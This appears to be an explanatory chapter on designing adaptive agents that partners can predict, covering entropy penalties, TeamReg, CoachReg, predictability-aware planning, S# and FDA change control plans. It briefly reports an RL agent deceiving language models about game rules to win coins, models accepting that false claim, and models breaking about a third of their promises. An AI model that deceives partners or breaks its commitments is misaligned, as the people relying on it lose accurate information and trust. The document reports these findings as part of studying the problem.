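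Trained agents have learned to exploit language models that weren't learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which two agents each draw rock, paper or scissors and then divide coins, which are worth more to the agent with the winning hand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learned to misstate which hand beats which to claim the coins. In the paper's examples, both GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim. These are single conversations with models that are no longer the strongest, so they don't show how often the trick would work. Both models went wrong by adjusting to what their partner told them when they could have checked it against the rules.

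## Designing agents that adapt in ways partners can follow

The language models that accepted a false claim about rock, paper and scissors followed their partner's lead too readily. Their developers could make them less responsive, but the fruit-gathering experiment showed that a fixed policy can be useless to a partner who needs help. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an agent's behaviour easier to follow while keeping it responsive, though most of these methods involve a trade-off.

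### Training an agent to avoid surprises

Jarne Ornia and colleagues made predictability part of the training objective. Their agents learn a policy π that maximises:

E[ Σ γᵗ *R*ₜ ] − *k* *h*(π)

The first term is the usual total reward *R*, with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. The second is a weight *k* times the entropy rate *h*, which is the average amount of new information per step. With a higher *k*, the agent should give up more reward to become more predictable.

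They trained three kinds of simulated robot with different weights. These are the average rewards:

| Weight *k* | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

A small weight on predictability barely reduced reward. With a weight of 0.05, the typical squared error in predicting Walker's next state fell by a factor of about 2.5, and Walker's reward didn't fall. With a weight of 0.5, Walker and Ant lost about 60 per cent of their reward and HalfCheetah lost 14 per cent. The rewards had standard deviations of roughly 1,000 to 1,700 points, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little.

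Some agents became predictable by doing less. Ant's episodes lasted longer with the highest weight, but it earned about 1.2 points a step instead of 3.7, which suggests it hardly moved. On a simulated motorway, agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step but more in total because they lasted longer. At a roundabout, however, they drove through at a constant high speed because it was the hardest part of the trip to predict.

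In another task, a robot could give up 5 per cent of its reward to switch off the moving obstacles in its way. Agents trained for predictability did this consistently, while standard agents didn't learn to do it. This is sensible when the obstacles are machines. But a purchasing agent trained the same way might drop a mill with irregular deliveries, even if its flour is better value.

The method also measures predictability using information that few partners have. During training, a model predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the action the agent has just chosen. The penalty therefore discourages actions with uncertain results, but doesn't directly discourage the agent from choosing its actions at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a non-random policy with the lowest possible penalty also has the lowest possible entropy rate, but an agent that randomises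 could still have a low penalty and surprise its partner.

### Acting as teammates expect

An older method, TeamReg, uses the teammates themselves as the observers. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to forecast its teammates' actions from what it could see, and to act as its teammates forecast. Agent *i*'s objective is:

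*J*ᵢ + λ₁ Σ *P*ᵢⱼ + λ₂ Σ *P*ⱼᵢ

*J*ᵢ is agent *i*'s ordinary reward, and *P*ᵢⱼ measures how well agent *i* predicts teammate *j*. The last term, *P*ⱼᵢ, measures how well teammate *j* predicts agent *i*, so λ₂ is the weight on being predictable.

They tried this on four tasks. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring must bounce a ball at a target. In Chase, two agents corner a fleeing target. In Compromise, a spring also joins two agents, but each earns a reward only for reaching its own landmark. The last column of the table covers a second method, CoachReg.

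| Task | Standard training | Forecasting teammates only | TeamReg | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 | 183 | 216 | 210 |
| Bounce | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Chase | 834 | 946 | 917 | 949 |
| Compromise | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 31.1 |

TeamReg clearly helped in Spread. Roy and colleagues also count Bounce as a success, though the gain there is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. TeamReg made no clear difference in Chase or in a simplified football game, and it halved the reward in Compromise.

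A good pair in Compromise takes turns, going to one agent's landmark and then the other's. With TeamReg, one agent often learned to drag the other around and collect all the rewards, but only when the weight on being predictable was high. The dragged agent was like an animal that always gives way to a rigid hawk. It eventually reached its own landmark by accident, learned that doing so brought a reward, and began to pull the other way. By then the dominant agent had learned a policy that didn't allow for compromise, and the average reward dropped.

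CoachReg did much better by making agents change together. Each agent has four sub-policies. During training, a "coach" program that sees everything picks one for the whole team, and each agent learns to work out the coach's pick from its own limited view. After the researchers removed the coach, the agents in most tasks still switched between sub-policies, usually at the same time. CoachReg was also the only method that reliably scored in the football game. The bakery and the mill could similarly both move to a holiday schedule when the calendar reaches December, changing their behaviour a lot without surprising each other.

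Both methods make an agent predictable to the teammates it trained with, but a new teammate might find it as hard to predict as people found the Hanabi agents with private conventions.

Developers can also train an agent to cope with partners who are hard to predict. Nguyen, Le and colleagues did this for the cooking game Overcooked in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* (2024). They saved copies of agents at different stages of training and had an observer program score how well it could predict each copy's next action. They then trained a new agent with partners from across the range of scores.

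When Nguyen and colleagues paired their new agent with programs that imitated human players, the better of its two versions earned 277 points in one kitchen and 114 in another, compared with 255 and 105 for the best competing method. Agents that trained only with unpredictable partners did worst, perhaps because they learned to do the whole job alone. The researchers didn't test whether partners could predict the new agent. Their method might therefore help the mill cope with an erratic bakery without making the bakery easier to predict.

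### Planning around what others expect

An agent doesn't have to be predictable all the time if it can tell when a surprise would cause trouble. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, built a robot planner that does this by turning its forecasting model on itself. The robot already uses the model to predict where others will go, so it can also estimate where they expect it to go. It then picks the plan with the lowest total cost:

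Σ [ *J*ₖ + γᵏ λ KL(plan, forecast) ]

*J*ₖ is the ordinary cost term for step *k*, such as distance from the goal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the plan's probabilities are from the forecast's. The weight λ sets how much predictability matters, and the discount γ reduces that weight for later steps, because the forecast will have changed by then.

A robot that gives too much weight to matching an observer's expectations can fail at its own job. In one test, the robot had to reach goal B, but an observer thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it was heading for goal A. With a weight of 20 or 40, the robot moved the way the observer expected. This made the observer more confident in A, which increased the penalty for turning towards B, and the robot never reached B. With a lower weight, it reached B and the observer gradually corrected its mistake.

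The bakery could face the same trade-off. Suppose its last order was 100 sacks, and the mill forecasts that each order will match the one before. The bakery then suddenly needs 140 sacks a week for four weeks. The bakery's agent chooses the order *x* that minimises (*x* − 140)² + λ(*x* − forecast)². If the plan and the forecast are bell curves of the same width, the second term is the KL penalty up to a constant factor.

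| Weight λ | Orders in weeks 1 to 4 | Mill's largest error | Bakery's total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140, 140, 140, 140 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 120, 130, 135, 138 | 20 | 38 |
| 9 | 104, 108, 111, 114 | 4 | 124 |

The heavier weight protects the mill from a sudden jump in orders, but even in the last week the bakery is ordering only about a third of the extra flour it needs. If the higher demand lasted indefinitely, the mill's errors would add up to 40 sacks with any of the three weights. Gradual change therefore spreads the same total error over more weeks, which helps if the mill can absorb a small error each week but not a large one.

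With a moderate weight on the predictability term, two simulated cars never got stuck when they met at a junction or merged into one lane. Without the term, they got stuck in 30 per cent of runs at the junction and 73 per cent at the merge, because each hesitated, expecting the other to hesitate. With the term, the forecast favoured one of two equally good outcomes, usually with the merging car giving way, and both cars followed it.

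Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed their car in recordings of human traffic. In the hardest of four scenes, it collided in 87 per cent of runs when predictability had no weight, in no runs when the weight was 75, and in 23 per cent when it was 120. The highest weight also halved the distance the car covered. These weights aren't comparable with the ones above, because they depend on the size of the other terms in the planner's objective. The recorded cars couldn't react to the planner, so this test shows that it drove more like a person, but not whether other drivers would find it easier to anticipate.

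The planner works only if the agent can approximate what others expect. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that car makers could agree on a standard forecasting model. The bakery has no model of the mill's expectations, but it can tell the mill that larger orders are coming. If the mill believes this, the bakery gets its flour and the mill isn't surprised.

### Announcing a strategy

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) gave an adaptive algorithm a way to do this. They first compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of repeated two-player games. S++ performed best overall. It holds a set of ready-made strategies called experts. One expert might propose a fair deal and punish a partner who breaks it, while another learns the best response.

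S++ chooses among the experts by comparing what each could earn with an aspiration level α, the average payoff it thinks it can get. It follows one expert for *m* rounds, then updates α using the average payoff R from those rounds:

new α = λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

Suppose λᵐ is 0.9, α is 3 and S++ keeps earning only 1 a round. After three such blocks, α falls to about 2.5. In the bakery's prisoner's dilemma, S++ would then start to consider having the two sides take turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5.

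S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study, it reached mutual cooperation with its human partners in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. The researchers then built S#, a version that could send messages before each round, using phrases from a fixed list to describe what its current expert was trying to do. S# also favoured experts that fitted its partner's latest proposal.

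In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Pairs of people and pairs made up of a person and S# cooperated about equally often, and messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both. People rated S#'s intentions as clear as those of human partners, and many thought it was a person.

Pairs of S# did even better, which Crandall and colleagues attribute to honesty and loyalty. S# based its messages on the strategy it was about to follow, so it usually did what it proposed. It also tended to keep cooperating once it had started. Many of the human players broke promises or abandoned a deal that was working, and nearly always earned less as a result. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if people had been as honest and loyal as S#.

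S#'s messages also included more threats than people's did. A partner can learn from a threat how the agent will respond to a defection that hasn't happened yet, which a record of cooperation can't show. The bakery needed this information about the punishing mill.

This clarity limited how freely S# could adapt. It could switch only among strategies that its designers had prepared and could describe in a few words, and it kept each one for several rounds. Its success with people also depended on the messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them. The evidence comes only from two-player games in which both players could see everything that happened.

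Language models can write much richer messages than S# could, but those messages may not match what the model will do. In the coloured-squares game, models broke about a third of their promises when nothing enforced them. A developer could copy S#'s design by having the model choose a plan and then using ordinary software both to announce it and to carry it out.

Even an agent that can keep its word may have a reason to lie. The bakery could announce an order of 140 sacks to make sure the mill has plenty in stock, then buy only 100. The mill would therefore have good reason to ask for a deposit, which would make the announcement part of a contract.

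### Agreeing the limits of change in advance

An agent can announce its next few steps, but a partner who depends on it for years may also want to know what future versions will be allowed to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, because a device that passed the agency's review may change when the maker retrains it.

Its answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the updates it describes without a new application for each. The latest version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain three things, which the FDA's December 2024 version describes in more detail:

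- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and release them. This covers how it manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance and carries out the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles and expects to retrain it for new cameras. Its plan might specify the cameras, the source of the new images, and the accuracy the retrained model must reach on images it wasn't trained on. Retraining would change the model's weights but not the list of permitted changes or the test. Each update must also keep the device safe and effective for all its intended patients. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications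 still require a new submission.

Other countries may also adopt such plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to do so. It is less clear how regulators will treat devices built on generative AI, such as language models. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess those devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

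The bakery could write a similar plan for its purchasing agent. It might promise that every new version will order between 80 and 120 sacks a week, pay within seven days, and pass a test on 200 recorded situations before the bakery uses it. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one in all 200, the mill can be 95 per cent confident that the two would decide differently in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of similar situations.

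This doesn't reveal how the agent behaves in situations missing from the test. If the mill has never shipped inferior flour, the records won't show how the agent responds to it. The bakery would have to add invented cases, which may be the ones the mill cares about most.

A test before each release also misses changes that happen between releases, when the agent edits its notes. Those edits might make the test results inaccurate, but a limit of 120 sacks enforced by separate software would still hold.

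The main drawback is that a plan can permit only changes that somebody has thought of, which suits retraining for a new camera but not open-ended adaptation. An open-ended agent could still operate inside fixed limits, but knowing those limits would barely help its partner predict what it would do within them.

### Who can follow the agent, and who can exploit it

The methods protect different kinds of predictability, and each one opens the agent to a different kind of abuse.

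| Method | What becomes easier to foresee | For whom | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | What happens after each action | An observer who knows the action | An opponent who gains from the agent's routine |
| TeamReg | The next action | Teammates from training | A teammate with different goals |
| Planning around forecasts | The next few actions | Anyone with a similar forecasting model | A partner who can influence the forecast |
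| Announcing a strategy | Upcoming actions, and some responses to defection | Anyone who understands the messages | A sender who lies |
| Change control plan | The limits on future versions | Anyone who can see the plan | A partner who can use the limits in bargaining |

The first three methods mainly keep an agent's actions predictable, so they suit problems like choosing a delivery day or merging into traffic. They are less useful to a bakery that wants to know whether the mill would tolerate a late payment. The bakery can learn that from the mill's threats and promises if the mill keeps its word, or from a change control plan if the test includes late payments.

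Other drivers can exploit the planner's avoidance of surprise, a weakness that is easy to miss because it looks like politeness. If drivers learn that the car ahead avoids surprising others, they can act as though it must give way. Once the forecasting model also predicts this, giving way becomes the car's highest-scoring plan. The same could happen to a purchasing agent if the mill kept sending invoices that assumed a price rise.

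Published limits can hurt the agent in bargaining too. If the mill knows the bakery must buy at least 80 sacks a week, it can raise the price with little fear of losing the order. The FDA's plans mostly avoid this problem because the agency reviews them on behalf of patients and has nothing to gain by exploiting a device. The bakery could likewise show its full plan to an independent auditor, who would confirm that each new version had passed its tests. The mill would see only the promises about maximum orders and payment dates.
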